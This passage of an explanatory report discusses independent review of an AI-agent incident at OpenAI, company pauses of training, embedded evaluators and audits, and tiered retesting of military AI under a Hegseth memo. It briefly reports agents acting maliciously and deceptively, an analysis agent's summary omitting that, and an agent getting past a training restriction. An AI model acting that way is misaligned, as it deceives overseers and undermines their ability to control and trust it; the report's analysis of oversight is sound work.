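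The reviewers also depended on language models, because there was too much material to read themselves. To read it all in six days, each of the three would have had to get through about eight messages a minute for eight hours a day. OpenAI covered the cost of the models, about $400,000 at list prices. The model they used most had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an analysis agent's summary omitted that another agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. The reviewers had no specific evidence that the omission was deliberate, but a judge model from another company, calibrated on human-labelled cases, would have been a safer choice.

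OpenAI could also remove material from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. One reader on LessWrong argued that the report could not count as independent, because OpenAI can decline to invite the same reviewers next time. Others replied that it was far better than a company's account of itself. Both points are fair. The review is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence of whether they would do it again, which an owner needs to know before a restart.

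#### Pauses, restarts and standing access

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, two days after the review came out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also had incidents, and reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused again after another agent got past a restriction during training. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards.

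These pauses correspond to the "what stops" column of a trigger table. The weak point is the last column, the condition for resuming, because OpenAI relied on its own confidence and no outside evaluator had to agree. If OpenAI had published a list of tests that the system must pass and had an outsider confirm the results, others could have judged whether a restart was justified.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how training and deployment led to the behaviour. Ideally, METR would have independent researchers carry out these investigations or at least review them.

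In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see a problem develop and would not have to wait for an invitation after an incident. But they may come to share the views of the people they work beside, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement. Illinois has instead required audits by law, so a company cannot choose whether to be audited. The value of such an audit still depends on who selects and pays the auditor, and on what the auditor may see and publish.

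### Whether retesting is too slow and costly

The main objection to retesting is that it takes time and money, and the delay can also do harm. A coastguard that waits three months for approval has no wildfire watch that summer. The objection is strongest for security repairs, because the fleet stays vulnerable while testers work.

The US military has recently given this argument more weight. On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, signed a memo on systems that defend against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Officials must reuse test results that another service has already accepted, and issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review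 unless a material change creates a new risk.

Much of this is compatible with careful retesting. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* states more exactly that the rule on repeat reviews applies to the same system, configuration and use case. For a team, the configuration has to mean the whole baseline, so a new model for one coder would count as a change. Interim approvals resemble a staged release, but they need an expiry date, or they can become permanent without anyone finishing the tests.

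Owners can save most of the time by matching the retest to the change. In a fictional year, the fleet undergoes 100 changes.

| Tier | Example | Retest | Changes | Tester-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New layout for the ground crew's display | Automated tests, half a day | 90 | 45 |
| 2 | Recognition model retrained within the agreed plan | Comparison and team tests, 5 days | 8 | 40 |
| 3 | New mission, or a change to the handover rule | Independent reassessment, 40 days | 2 | 80 |

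The total is 165 tester-days, compared with 4,000 if every change had a full reassessment. The saving depends on putting each change in the right tier, and developers under pressure will tend to choose the lowest. Spot checks are a poor safeguard against this. If two of the 90 changes in the first tier belonged in the third, fully reassessing ten of the 90 at random would take another 400 tester-days and have only about a one in five chance of including at least one of the two. A better safeguard is for the owner and the independent testers to agree beforehand which parts of the system always put a change in the third tier, and for a program to check each change against that list.

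For an urgent security repair, the owner can switch off the exposed function while testers work. If the fleet needs that function, the crew can install the repair after one day of testing the "never" requirements and complete the remaining tests afterwards. If those tests are not finished by a fixed date, the fleet returns to the restricted service.

Even a tiered system needs enough qualified testers, and in the US military their number has fallen. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, comprising 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The department said the cut would remove duplicated work. The 2025 CNAS report on military AI testing had called for more investment in test staff and infrastructure.

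The staff cut matters particularly for Directive 3000.09 because, under the Department of Defense's 2023 text, the director of that office directs the tests of new operating states and any whole-system tests after a changed transition. With fewer people to examine each change, the office might direct fewer tests, which would not break any rule.

The White House memorandum asks for standard methods of testing AI for national security, including methods for systems already in service. It also asks for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. A range would relieve a shortage of places to run trials, but the department would still need people to design the trials and judge the results.
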